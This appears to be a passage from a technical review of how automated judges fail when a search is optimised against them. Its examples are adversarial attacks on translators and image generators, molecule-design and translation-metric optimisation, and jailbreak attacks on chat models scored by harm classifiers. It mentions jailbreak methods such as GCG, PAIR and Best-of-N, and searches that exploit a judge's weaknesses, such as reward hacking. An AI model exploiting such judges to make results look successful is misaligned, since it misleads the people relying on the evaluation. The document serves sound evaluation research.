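Raina and Gales developed a similar attack independently. They also replaced words in the source with synonyms to change the sentiment of the translation, but used news instead of film reviews. They attacked English-German and English-Russian models that Facebook's research group had submitted to a 2019 translation competition. The attack ranks each source word by how much its deletion changes the sentiment score of the translation.

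The attack required a sentiment classifier for the source language to give the altered sentence the same label as the original. It had fewer safeguards on the output, since the translation did not have to change by any minimum amount and the classifier that guided the search also measured the result.

As the attack replaced more words, the share of translations with the desired sentiment rose by more than 30% for German to English but by less than 20% for Russian to English. Raina and Gales compared this with a direct attack, in which they replaced words in the English translation with synonyms. The direct attack doesn't use the translation system, so it shows how much synonyms alone can change the classifier's output.

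For Russian, the direct attack always had the greater effect, so the classifier's sensitivity to wording could explain a shift as large as the one Raina and Gales observed, though it may not have been the cause. For German, the attack through the translator was stronger until it had replaced about 40% of the words. Raina and Gales explain that a translator can introduce words with a strong sentiment, whereas the direct attack can only use synonyms of words already there. This makes it more likely that the translator contributed to the shift, but a changed source sentence could also introduce such words.

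The paper's two printed examples show how hard it is to tell whether the attack changed the translation's sentiment or only fooled the classifier. In one, a German football report says that a defender "unluckily" scored an own goal. The attack replaced the German word with "deplorabel", which the translation model left out, and the classifier's score rose from 8% to 61% positive. The omission is a translation error, but many readers would probably not find the new translation much more cheerful.

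In the Russian example, an agreement was to open Skopje's path "to NATO and the EU". The attack inserted a phrase meaning "for the good of", and the translation changed to say Skopje would "benefit NATO and the EU". The positive sentiment score rose from 21% to 48%. The translator had mostly followed the new Russian sentence, so much of the change came from the source text.

### Human checks in the two studies

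Raina and Gales asked three volunteers to judge the sentiment of 50 pairs of original and altered source sentences for each translation task. The sentiment stayed the same in all the English pairs, 98% of the Russian pairs and 96% of the German pairs. These shares are much higher than the 72% for ACT, but they came from human judges rather than a classifier. The sentences were also news, which often expresses little sentiment, and the attack had a constraint that ACT normally lacks.

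The volunteers were given Google Translate's English versions of the German and Russian sentences. In another task, they had to identify which sentences an attack had altered, and for German they were right only 49% of the time. The altered football report contains "für die Beschluss", a gender error that a German speaker would notice at once. The volunteers may therefore have relied on the English versions, which could have hidden changes in the source.

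Raina and Gales labelled the sentiment of 200 translations for each language pair, 100 from original sentences and 100 from attacked ones. Their agreement with the classifier was 93% on the original sentences and 89% on the attacked ones for German to English, and 92% and 87% for Russian to English. They conclude that the attack mainly affects the translation models rather than the classifier.

The figures of 89% and 87% are not precision in the sense used for ACT, because the volunteers labelled a random sample of attacked translations, including many whose label had probably been the same before the attack. If 30% of the German sample had changed label and agreement on the rest stayed at 93%, agreement on the changed translations would have to be about 80% to give a total of 89%. If only 20% had changed, it would be 73%, close to the figure for ACT. But with 100 translations in each group,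 the drop from 93% to 89% could easily be chance.

| Check | Sadrizadeh and colleagues | Raina and Gales |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier for scoring | Yes | No |
| Translation has to change substantially | Yes | No |
| Source has to keep its class | In one additional run | Yes |
| People read the source | No | 50 pairs per task |
| People read the translation | 80 counted successes | 100 attacked translations for each of two tasks |
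| Same people compared the source with its translation | No | No |

Sadrizadeh and colleagues criticise the parallel attack because nothing in it ensures that it misleads the translator instead of the classifier. This is a fair criticism of the search, but Raina and Gales took more care over changes to the source, which can produce false successes just as the classifier's misreadings can. Combining the two studies' safeguards would have covered both problems better than either study did, although confirming that the translation was wrong would still have required a bilingual reader.

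### Later work

The success rates were measured on Marian and mBART50, conventional translation models from an earlier generation, with classifiers that were small by current standards. GPT-3.5 resisted typos in the tests by Peters and Martins, but ACT replaces whole words, so that result doesn't show how a newer translator would respond to it. No one appears to have published a repeat of the French reading test with a current language model as the translator.

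C4DT's *MAXIM*, an EPFL page about the project behind ACT, describes another of the project's attacks, which adds a word between two sentences so that the translator may ignore the second. Judging whether this attack worked doesn't require a sentiment classifier. If the added word doesn't change the second sentence's meaning, the translation should still include that sentence, and leaving it out is the translator's error.

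## Image generators searched with image classifiers

A text-guided image generator draws a picture from a written prompt. If the prompt asks for a photo of a cat, an image classifier can be used to check whether the picture contains one. Liu and colleagues built a search method called SAGE that uses such checks to look for inputs that make a generator leave out the requested object. They found that most of the images scoring highest for a missing object did contain the object, and the classifier had failed to detect it, even though this task looks easier than judging the sentiment of a translation.

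The generators they tested, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd and GLIDE, date from 2021 to 2023, so their failure rates don't apply to current generators.

### How SAGE finds a failure

A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts from a set of random numbers called the latent variable. It turns them into a picture in many small steps, guided by the prompt. With a different latent variable, the same prompt gives a different picture. SAGE searches in a loop:

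1. **Draw a picture.** The prompt starts as "A photo of a" followed by a common object, such as "cat".
2. **Score the picture.** Several classifiers each estimate the probability that it contains the object.
3. **Adjust the input.** SAGE calculates how small changes to the input would affect those probabilities, then moves the input in the direction that lowers them.
4. **Repeat.** The search continues until the classifiers no longer detect the object or it reaches a limit, which is 500 rounds for latent variables.

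SAGE can change the generator's input in three ways. It can shift the latent variable slightly, or add words to the prompt, chosen from at least 100 that a language model proposes for each position. It can also add an invented token, which is a list of numbers in the format the generator uses for words but doesn't correspond to any real word.

Shifting the latent variable can't change what the picture should show, since the prompt is still for a cat. The generator should be able to produce a cat from any latent variable it might plausibly have started with. But by a statistical test, 12.7% of the latent variables SAGE found for Stable Diffusion 2.1 were unlikely to be random samples. Added words can change what the picture should show, so people checked that the new prompts made sense. With an invented token, nobody can say what the prompt means. Liu and colleagues assume that the picture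 should still show the original object, because the new prompt is similar to the old one according to the model that encodes them.

### Combining four classifiers

To reduce false failures, SAGE uses an ensemble that includes a vision transformer (a standard image classifier), an object detector and a classifier designed to withstand corrupted images. These models still made errors when a picture's style changed drastically, and they remained sensitive to adversarial noise. Liu and colleagues therefore trained another classifier on edge maps, which show only the outlines in a picture, so that it has to rely on shape rather than colour or texture.

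If Pᵢ is the probability that classifier i gives for the object, the ensemble's score for a missing object is

D = Σ (1 − 2Pᵢ).

With four classifiers, D runs from −4, when all give the object a probability of 1, to 4, when all give it a probability of 0. Suppose a strange texture leads the first three to give a cat a probability of 0.1 each. Their combined score is 2.4 out of 3, which leaves the search little to gain. If the edge classifier still gives the cat 0.9, the total drops to 1.6 out of 4, and the search can raise the score further by changing the cat's shape. But with a cutoff at zero, this picture would already count as a failure, despite the edge classifier's result.

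In 40 runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding the edge classifier raised the share of failures that people confirmed from 32.5% (13 runs) to 77.5% (31 runs). The 95% confidence intervals, about 20% to 48% and 62% to 88%, don't overlap. Liu and colleagues call this share the "true negative rate", but it is precision as defined here. They tested only the edge classifier's effect, so the contribution of the other three is unknown.

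The classifiers can also share errors, as with the two trained on the same translations in ACT. When Liu and colleagues searched for images that would pass as a chosen object, they found distorted pictures that both a standard and a corruption-robust classifier labelled with high confidence, although people could not recognise anything in them. One showed white texture with black spots, a distinctive feature of Dalmatians. In a search for missing objects, this kind of error would hide a failure. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that combining several scoring models when training generators reduced exploitation of the models' weaknesses but could not fully prevent it.

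### What people confirmed

Seven graduate students rated the images, with three assigned at random to each image. Each rater scored how well the image matched the prompt from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. For 76% of the images, all three raters gave the same score, or two agreed and the third differed by one point.

The table shows the share of searches in which people confirmed the failure. The classifiers had reported success in every search, so these shares are also the classifiers' precision.

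| Generator | Changed latent variable | Added invented token |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 80.7% | 87.5% |
| DeepFloyd | 74.6% | 84.2% |
| GLIDE | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 85.0% | not tested |

Liu and colleagues say that over 80% of the failures came from the generator, which matches the 80.7% for latent variables on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The other 19.3% of those searches, about 99 of 512, were false positives. On DeepFloyd, about a quarter were false positives. Excluding the improbable latent variables as well would leave about 70% of the searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as valid successes (0.807 × 0.873).

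The human check also showed a much larger lead for SAGE over a standard gradient attack than the classifiers' count did. The classifiers counted the standard attack as successful in 64.3% of searches and SAGE in 100%. People confirmed only 12.5% for the standard attack and 80.7% for SAGE.

The raters judged how well each picture matched its prompt, which is a broader test than whether a classifier detects a cat. A picture could score low because the cat is badly distorted. The generator has then failed, even if the classifier was wrong to report that there was no cat.

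### Failures the classifiers missed

Checking only flagged images can't measure the classifiers' recall. The search over prompts gives some idea of how many failures they missed, because Liu and colleagues generated 100 new images for each prompt and compared the failure rates according to people and to the classifiers. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people judged 67.5% of the images to be failures, while the classifiers flagged 45.4%.

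The gap was much larger for "A photo of a cat drawing a flower". The classifiers reported failures in 6% of the images, while people reported them in 95%. The generator tended to produce a drawing of a cat and a flower, so the cat was present but wasn't drawing. To allow for such cases, SAGE counts a prompt as a success if the failure rate exceeds 10%, compared with 80% for invented tokens. Even this lower threshold would have excluded the flower prompt if the search had relied on the classifiers' 6% figure. A prompt that the classifiers never flag won't reach the human raters.

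Planting known errors is one way to measure what a judge misses. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) edits images so that they violate the prompt in ways that are easy to overlook, such as adding a second banana when the prompt asks for one. A judge that accepts an edited image has missed an error. This test measures the judge's recall on planted errors, but a generator's own errors may be easier or harder to spot.

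### Drawing the same prompt again

A classifier may misjudge a single picture because of some accidental detail. Generating more pictures from the same prompt with new latent variables changes such details, so a high failure rate over many pictures is stronger evidence that the generator is at fault. With the prompt "A photo of a cat tracking bears", 96% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 lacked a cat. If a classifier missed 10% of ordinary cats and its errors were independent, it would miss about 10 cats in 100 images that each contained one, and it would be practically impossible for it to miss 96.

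But the errors may not be independent. Suppose a word in the prompt makes the generator draw everything as an ink sketch. A classifier that relies on fur texture might miss the cat every time, so 100 images would repeat the same mistake. Human ratings can rule this out. For "A photo of a cat fighting fish", the classifiers marked 96% of images as failures and people marked 97%. The generator had apparently treated "fighting fish" as the name of a fish.

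A comparison prompt helps show which word is responsible for a failure. "A photo of a cat chasing dogs" failed 66% of the time, but changing "chasing" to "playing with" reduced the failure rate to 29%. Evaluators also need a baseline because generators can fail without any attack. For five objects that SAGE identified as fragile, GLIDE produced unrelated images 50.5% of the time with the plain template, compared with 2.7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

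Failures can depend heavily on the latent variable (the random starting point) even when the prompt is difficult. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026), two older versions of Stable Diffusion included all four requested objects in 27% and 31% of images, but for about 80% of the prompts, at least one of 11 starting points gave a complete image. If every prompt had the same chance of success, 11 attempts would have produced a complete image for 97% or 98% of them. Some prompts must therefore be much harder than others, which a single image per prompt would not reveal.

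Sampling a new latent variable can't test an attack on the latent variable itself, because it removes the attack. Liu and colleagues instead explored latent variables near the attacked ones and found connected regions that produced similar distorted images, even with different prompts. This shows that the failures were not isolated, but it doesn't rule out classifier error, because similar images can mislead a classifier in the same way.

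### Vision-language models as judges

More recent studies often use a vision-language model as the judge. Such a model can answer written questions about a picture. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used one to search for combinations of objects and attributes that generators can't draw. It generates 25 images for each combination and asks the judge multiple-choice questions about the object and its attributes. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the combination counts as a failure. The search found 247,430 failures for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

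To validate the judge, Chen and colleagues compared its answers with people's on five images for each object and attribute. Agreement was 96% for objects and either 84% or 86% for attributes (the paper gives both figures). They did not report precision for the combinations that the search had flagged, and it could be lower. Suppose the judge recognises every object but misreads one attribute in half of the correct images. Pooling the two questions then gives a success rate of about 75%, so every object paired with that attribute counts as a failure. Generating more than 25 images would make this result more stable without correcting it.

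*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) avoided that gap by having people label every image. The prompts were written by hand for 27 kinds of failure, so no judge selected the examples. On prompts where some generators succeeded and others failed, the paper's judge matched the human labels 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for an earlier automatic score. The vision-language models struggled with many of the same things as the generators and often missed distorted anatomy. They were also more likely to approve an image when given the original prompt, so Hayes and colleagues replaced the prompt with questions such as "How many dogs are in this image?"

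The errors can differ sharply between judges. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) reports how people and two automatic judges assessed 398 images, each chosen by a separate vision-language model as the best of 16 attempts at a prompt. People judged 118 of the images wrong. From the paper's percentages, we can calculate how well the two automatic judges would have identified these failures, separately and combined.

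| Rule for counting a failure | Images flagged | Confirmed by people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Object detector rejects | 161 | 102 | 63% | 86% |
| Vision-language model rejects | 91 | 77 | 85% | 65% |
| Either judge rejects | 167 | 105 | 63% | 89% |
| Both judges reject | 85 | 74 | 87% | 63% |

Requiring both judges to reject an image gives much higher precision than the detector alone, but only slightly higher than the vision-language model alone. It also misses more than a third of the failures.

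The way the images were selected also affects how often the judge is wrong. The vision-language judge accepted 34.7% of the wrong images in this set, but only 18.8% of the wrong images drawn at random from a version of the generator with further training. Bhatnagar attributes the gap to the selection, which favours mistakes that vision-language models overlook, and two other such judges made the same kind of error. The difference between the generators may also have contributed. A search for failures would have the opposite bias, favouring correct images that its judge rejects.

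Judges have made errors in both directions. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes a search for a picture of a clock showing 4:45. The search satisfied the judge by writing "4:45" on the clock face instead of setting the hands. In *KnowVis* (2026), the judge was too strict about text in images and misclassified decorative lettering on an object as an added annotation. A search for failures could exploit this strictness by producing acceptable pictures that contain lettering.

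*NegT2IBench* (2026) directly checked whether its evaluator was too strict. Its 36 annotators labelled 600 images, with three labels for each. The evaluator rejected fewer of the images that people had accepted than any judge it was compared with. This is better evidence about false failures than overall agreement, but the check involved no adversarial search.

A judge's accuracy can also change as generators improve. *GenEval* (2023) reported 91% agreement between its detector-based evaluator and people on images where all five annotators agreed. *EPIC* (2026) described the benchmark as affected by drift and used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to recheck images the evaluator had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 accepted some of them, including pictures of a backpack and of five cars on a street. But without human labels, a disagreement between two automatic judges doesn't show which one is wrong.

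## Second classifiers as controls: molecule design and translation metrics

A second classifier can check the one that guided a search, but only for mistakes the two don't share. Classifiers make mistakes for at least three reasons, and each requires a different check.

- **The training run.** Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different classifiers. Training again with another random seed, the number that fixes those choices, should remove errors that come from chance.
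- **The training data.** If every review that mentions a certain actor is favourable, a classifier may treat his name as praise. A new seed won't help, but a classifier trained on other reviews may not make the mistake.
- **The idea of the task.** Two classifiers trained on different reviews may both count pleasant words when the question is whether the reviewer liked the film. They will agree about a sarcastic review and both be wrong. It takes people, or a classifier built on another definition of the task, to show the error.

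ACT's two classifiers were trained on the same data, so the second was a weak check on errors that came from that data. A drug design experiment measured errors from the data and errors from the training run separately.

### Three scores for one molecule

Drug designers use programs that search for new molecules much as an attack searches for perturbations. A classifier estimates how likely a molecule is to act on a chosen protein, and the program generates molecules that score higher. A high-scoring molecule may be active, or it may only fool the classifier.

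In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization* (2019), Renz and colleagues looked for signs that molecule searches exploit the classifier that guides them. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto describe and repeat the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022). The experiment uses three small datasets, which label molecules as active or inactive against the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2 respectively. Renz and colleagues split each dataset at random into two halves with the same share of active molecules, then trained three classifiers.

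| Score | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation score | First half | Guides the search |
| Model control | First half, with another random seed | Shows errors from one training run |
| Data control | Second half | Shows errors from the choice of training data |

All three classifiers are random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The score is the share of trees that vote "active".

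If a molecule has a high optimisation score and a low model-control score, the data can't explain the difference, because both forests were trained on the same molecules. Renz and colleagues call this a model-specific bias. A high optimisation score with a low data-control score indicates a data-specific bias, but training on other data also produces a different forest, so this gap can include model-specific bias too. If the optimisation, model-control and data-control scores were 0.80, 0.65 and 0.35, the training run would account for a gap of 0.15 and the data for a further 0.30.

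Three programs then searched for molecules with higher optimisation scores. One mutated and recombined molecules, one was a neural network that wrote them as text, and one moved through a numerical encoding of them. The optimisation score rose during the search, while both control scores levelled off at much lower values and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the programs were exploiting biases in the guiding classifier and recommended stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

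### Whether the classifiers already disagreed

That conclusion assumes the three classifiers agree about ordinary molecules. To check this, Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset before training and scored those molecules with all three classifiers, without running any search.

The optimisation and data-control scores already differed. The average difference grew with the optimisation score and reached about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules in each dataset. For EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. A search that found more molecules like these would therefore produce a gap of at least 0.3 without exploiting anything.

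Selection alone can produce such a gap. If someone picks molecules because one imperfect score is high, some of those scores will be high by luck, and a second score will usually be lower. This happens whether a program searches for the molecules or a chemist takes the top few from a list.

Langevin and colleagues next estimated what control scores to expect during the search. For each generated molecule, they drew ten control scores from held-out molecules with a similar optimisation score. They used these draws to build a range that should contain 95% of the scores. The control scores during the search never fell below this range, so the initial disagreement could account for the whole gap.

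However, the test is lenient because the range seems to describe individual molecules, while the curves compared with it are averages over many. An average could fall well below its expected value and still be inside the range. The baseline also rests on little data, since a tenth of the EGFR data is about 84 molecules, of which perhaps four are active. Langevin and colleagues enlarged the held-out sets tenfold with close chemical variants, which smooths the estimates but adds little independent evidence. If a search reaches scores above those of every held-out molecule, there is no baseline for those scores.

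The reply is also less convincing for the model control. On held-out molecules, the difference between the model control score and the optimisation score did not grow at high scores as it did for the data control. Disagreement that existed before the search is therefore a weaker explanation for the gap that opened during it.

A second experiment by Langevin and colleagues gives better support. They built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, they used more trees and stopped each tree from splitting the data into very small groups, which makes it harder for the classifiers to memorise single molecules. The control scores now followed the optimisation score without a major gap.

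But the searches also started from different molecules. Renz and colleagues used a random sample from ChEMBL, a large public database, whereas Langevin and colleagues used their held-out molecules, which resemble the training data. Starting there may have kept the search among molecules on which the classifiers agreed, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from better classifiers. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the searches may still exploit biases, although elsewhere they attribute the gap more firmly to the initial disagreement.

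Agreement between the classifiers also did not guarantee useful molecules. Some molecules from the two new tasks had long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds or the same ring repeated many times, which no chemist would want in a drug. None of the three classifiers had learned to judge whether a molecule was stable or possible to make, so all of them could give these molecules high scores. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, still lists exploiting the scoring function as a risk for programs trained to maximise it.

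### Measuring agreement before an attack

The same baseline would help in studies of translators, image generators and chat models. For an attack on a translator, an evaluator could measure it as follows:

1. Give both classifiers the translations of unperturbed sentences.
2. Group these translations by the guiding classifier's label and confidence, and record how often the held-out classifier agrees in each group.
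3. Compare each group with attacked translations that received the same label with similar confidence.

If the held-out classifier agrees with the guiding classifier on 90% of the ordinary translations in one group but only 65% of the attacked ones, 10 points of the disagreement would have occurred without the attack. The other 25 may mean that the search found weaknesses in the guiding classifier, or that attacked sentences lead to odd translations that are hard for any classifier to judge. Translations of randomly altered sentences would help separate these explanations, because they are also odd but no search selected them.

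Published accuracies can't replace this baseline because they don't show how often both classifiers are wrong on the same review. ACT's two classifiers were wrong on roughly 11% and 9% of ordinary reviews. Both would be wrong on about 1% if their errors were independent, but on up to 9% if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

The baseline also can't show which classifier is right when they disagree. In the EGFR data, each half contained about 20 active molecules. If one type of active molecule appeared only in the first half, the data control might wrongly give it a low score. In an attack study, a held-out classifier can reject real successes in the same way.

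### Translation metrics that both choose and score

Translation researchers have a similar problem when they use the same metric to choose among candidate translations and to report the quality of the result. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. Their main example is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates several translations with a model and outputs the one that a metric rates most similar, on average, to the others.

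They generated 20 candidates per sentence with Tower-v2, a language model built for translation. The table shows how scores changed from the model's ordinary output, which it produces by picking the most likely next word at each step. All three metrics use 100-point scales.

| Translation | Metric used to choose | Change in COMET | Change in BLEURT | Change in chrF |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English to Chinese | COMET | +1.16 | −0.34 | −3.48 |
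| English to Chinese | BLEURT | −0.16 | +1.44 | −4.32 |
| English to German | COMET | +1.31 | +0.99 | −1.25 |
| English to German | BLEURT | +0.30 | +2.39 | −1.75 |

In each row, the metric used to choose the translations rose most. For German, COMET and BLEURT each rose when the other was used to choose, so a researcher who chose with one and checked with the other would have reported an improvement. The same happened for German to English and Chinese to English. The problem also appeared with language models used as judges. When Prometheus 2 was used to choose the Chinese-to-English translations, its score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

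A higher score may still reflect a better translation, so Pombal and colleagues looked for signs of inflated scores in individual sentences. They first compared the ordinary outputs of a large and a small version of Tower-v2, which were selected without a metric. chrF and COMET agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. They then compared the small model's ordinary translations with those chosen using COMET. Sentences whose chrF score hadn't changed gained almost two COMET points on average. Normally, a difference that large between two systems would mean that people preferred the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

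Choosing with BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly, though less. The two metrics correlate at 0.75 on individual sentences, and Pombal and colleagues attribute such correlations to similar training data and architectures.

chrF is not a neutral standard here, because it penalises good paraphrases. But Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings of English-to-Chinese translations from a 2024 competition. In that competition, the version of Tower-v2 that chose its output with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to people.

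Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested more directly whether a different metric works as a check. They generated 128 candidate translations per passage with Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, and had people mark the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing among the candidates with a single metric generally did not improve on the ordinary output.

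Other metrics often failed to detect this. When researchers used a metric called MetricX-QE to choose translations, people rated the results worse than ordinary translations, but six other neural metrics gave them higher average scores. One of the six was closely related to MetricX-QE, but most were not. COMET and BLEURT gave them lower scores, so detecting the problem with a second metric depended on which metric the researchers used.

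In one Chinese passage, a seller says an order hasn't been shipped yet. MetricX and one version of COMET favoured a fluent English translation saying the item was out of stock, while two other versions of COMET scored it lower. Kovacs and colleagues found that choosing translations by their average ranking across many metrics gave results that people rated significantly better than the ordinary output. SAGE's ensemble of image classifiers relies on the same idea. But a metric that helps choose an output can't independently check it, so a larger ensemble leaves fewer metrics for scoring.

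### Correcting an inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations that COMET did not help to choose. It then replaces the real COMET score with the predicted one for translations that COMET did choose. Like Langevin and colleagues' expected ranges, MintAdjust learns how scores relate before any optimisation and applies that relationship afterwards. Neither method needs human labels.

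In the main results, MintAdjust showed little benefit over uncorrected COMET. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely each metric matched human judgments when comparing the COMET-guided system with its rivals, with 1 being a perfect match. MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET scored 0.8277. For comparisons with the strongest rivals, MintAdjust scored 0.6846 and uncorrected COMET scored 0.6775.

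A version that used only metrics with access to a reference translation, and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.8656. But it was the best of 18 variants tried on the same competition data, so part of the gain may be luck. The correction is also limited because the other metrics' scores may be inflated. If every metric overrates the same mistake, the predicted score will also be too high.

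### How often a second classifier repeats the error

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured how often an image altered to fool one classifier also fools another. They were studying the risk to deployed systems, but their experiment also shows how well a held-out classifier would catch a guiding classifier's errors.

Researchers trained neural networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. They then altered images to fool one network and tested those images on 100 others. For handwritten digits, they made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images, and an altered image fooled another network 8% of the time on average. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the average was 36%. A second network trained from different starting weights would therefore have caught most of the errors on digits but repeated more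 than a third of those on photographs.

A different type of classifier did much worse as a check. Katzir and Elovici tested random forests on the altered digits, and 74% of the digits fooled them. The forests may be sensitive to any change of that size, which random alterations of the same size would test. Either way, a different architecture does not guarantee that a second classifier will avoid the first one's mistakes.

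The rates also varied widely between images. Altered versions of most digits fooled few or none of the other networks, but those of a handful of digits fooled at least 80% of them. The average rate is therefore little help in judging whether a particular success is real.

In another test, Katzir and Elovici made matching sets of altered photographs against two networks that differed only in their starting weights. The two sets had the same outcome on other networks 80% of the time, but much of this agreement came from images that fooled none of those networks. Without these images, agreement fell to 27%. Agreement between a guiding and a held-out classifier can be misleading for the same reason. Most attacks change nothing, so the two classifiers will agree on most outputs even if they disagree on the successful attacks. The useful figure is how often they agree on outputs that the guiding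 classifier has flagged.

These rates may be lower than those for other attacks, because the method stopped as soon as an image crossed the first network's decision boundary. An attack that continues until its guiding classifier is confident, as ACT does, may produce errors that more classifiers share.

### What a second opinion is worth

The value of a held-out classifier depends on how often it confirms real changes and how often it repeats the guiding classifier's misreadings. Suppose a guiding classifier reports 400 changed outputs, of which 200 are real changes and 200 are misreadings, and a held-out classifier confirms 90% of the real ones. The table uses Katzir and Elovici's three averages as example rates of repeated misreadings.

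| Share of misreadings repeated | Real changes confirmed | Misreadings confirmed | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 180 | 16 | 92% |
| 36% | 180 | 72 | 71% |
| 74% | 180 | 148 | 55% |

Without the second classifier, precision would be 50%, so in the last row the check adds almost nothing. A confirmation multiplies the odds that a change is real by the rate at which the second classifier confirms real changes, divided by the rate at which it confirms the guiding classifier's misreadings. Here the multiplier falls from about 11 to 2.5 and then to 1.2. To measure the rate for misreadings, people have to identify a sample of them during the attack. Ordinary outputs can't be substituted because the classifiers may share errors more or less often on attacked ones.

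Adding classifiers helps less than it seems when their errors are correlated. If k classifiers have an average error correlation of ρ, and every pair is about equally correlated, they provide as much evidence as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would predict fewer than one such item. However many similar models someone adds, n can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

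*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.206, for ten judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore removed only part of the dependence. None of these tests involved an attack, so they provide a baseline rather than an estimate for attacked outputs.

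When judges make the same errors, the errors alone don't show why. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset, but the paper notes that some items may be harder than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Both kinds of judge may have read the instructions too literally, missed unstated conventions or absorbed similar habits in training, and the data can't separate these explanations. If the judges share a misunderstanding of the task, a new seed, dataset or architecture may not remove it.

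The held-out classifier may also share errors with the target model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. In an attack study, such a judge misses a real failure, and a second judge from the same family as the target may miss it too.

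## Jailbreak attempts scored by automated judges

When a judge sorts a chat model's answers into "harmful" and "harmless", a jailbreak attempt can't change which class the right answer belongs to. So if the judge counts an attempt as a success, either the chat model gave a harmful answer or the judge mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one.

The second kind of error is easy to make because a chat model can stop refusing without giving any real help.

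### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Early studies often searched answers for standard refusal phrases and counted any without them as a success. This method can badly overstate how well an attack works. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

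They then had five paid labellers score 1,361 answers from 0 (not jailbroken) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and compared the median scores with automatic evaluators' scores. In the table, bias is the evaluator's average score minus the human average. The last column shows how well each evaluator's ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Evaluator | Bias | Rank correlation |
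|---|---:|---:|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge, a language model with a harm scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained version | −0.023 | 0.900 |

The search for refusal phrases tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks that overcome refusals also make the model less capable. To test this, they gave requests altered by the attacks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered the originals. The attacks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions altered in the same ways.

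Their own evaluator, StrongREJECT, scores a refusal as 0 and any other answer as the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. They also trained a small language model to imitate these scores, and the last row of the table is for this version.

### An audit with 6,642 human labels

Two years later, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported much worse results for automated judges, including the same HarmBench classifier. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400, and tested four open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five attacks that differ in how they use a judge.

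| Attack | Use of a judge during the attack |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | None, and the request stays unaltered |
| GCG | None |
| PAIR | Grouped with the attacks that use none, but described as using judge feedback |
| Best-of-N | A judge picks from many answers |
| GCG-REINFORCE | A judge's scores steer the search |

The inconsistency over PAIR makes it hard to attribute any difference between the groups to judge feedback.

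People rated the answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid others to label 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For the main comparison, they used a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the judges did little better than guessing. For unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% accurate on the larger Gemma-27B's.

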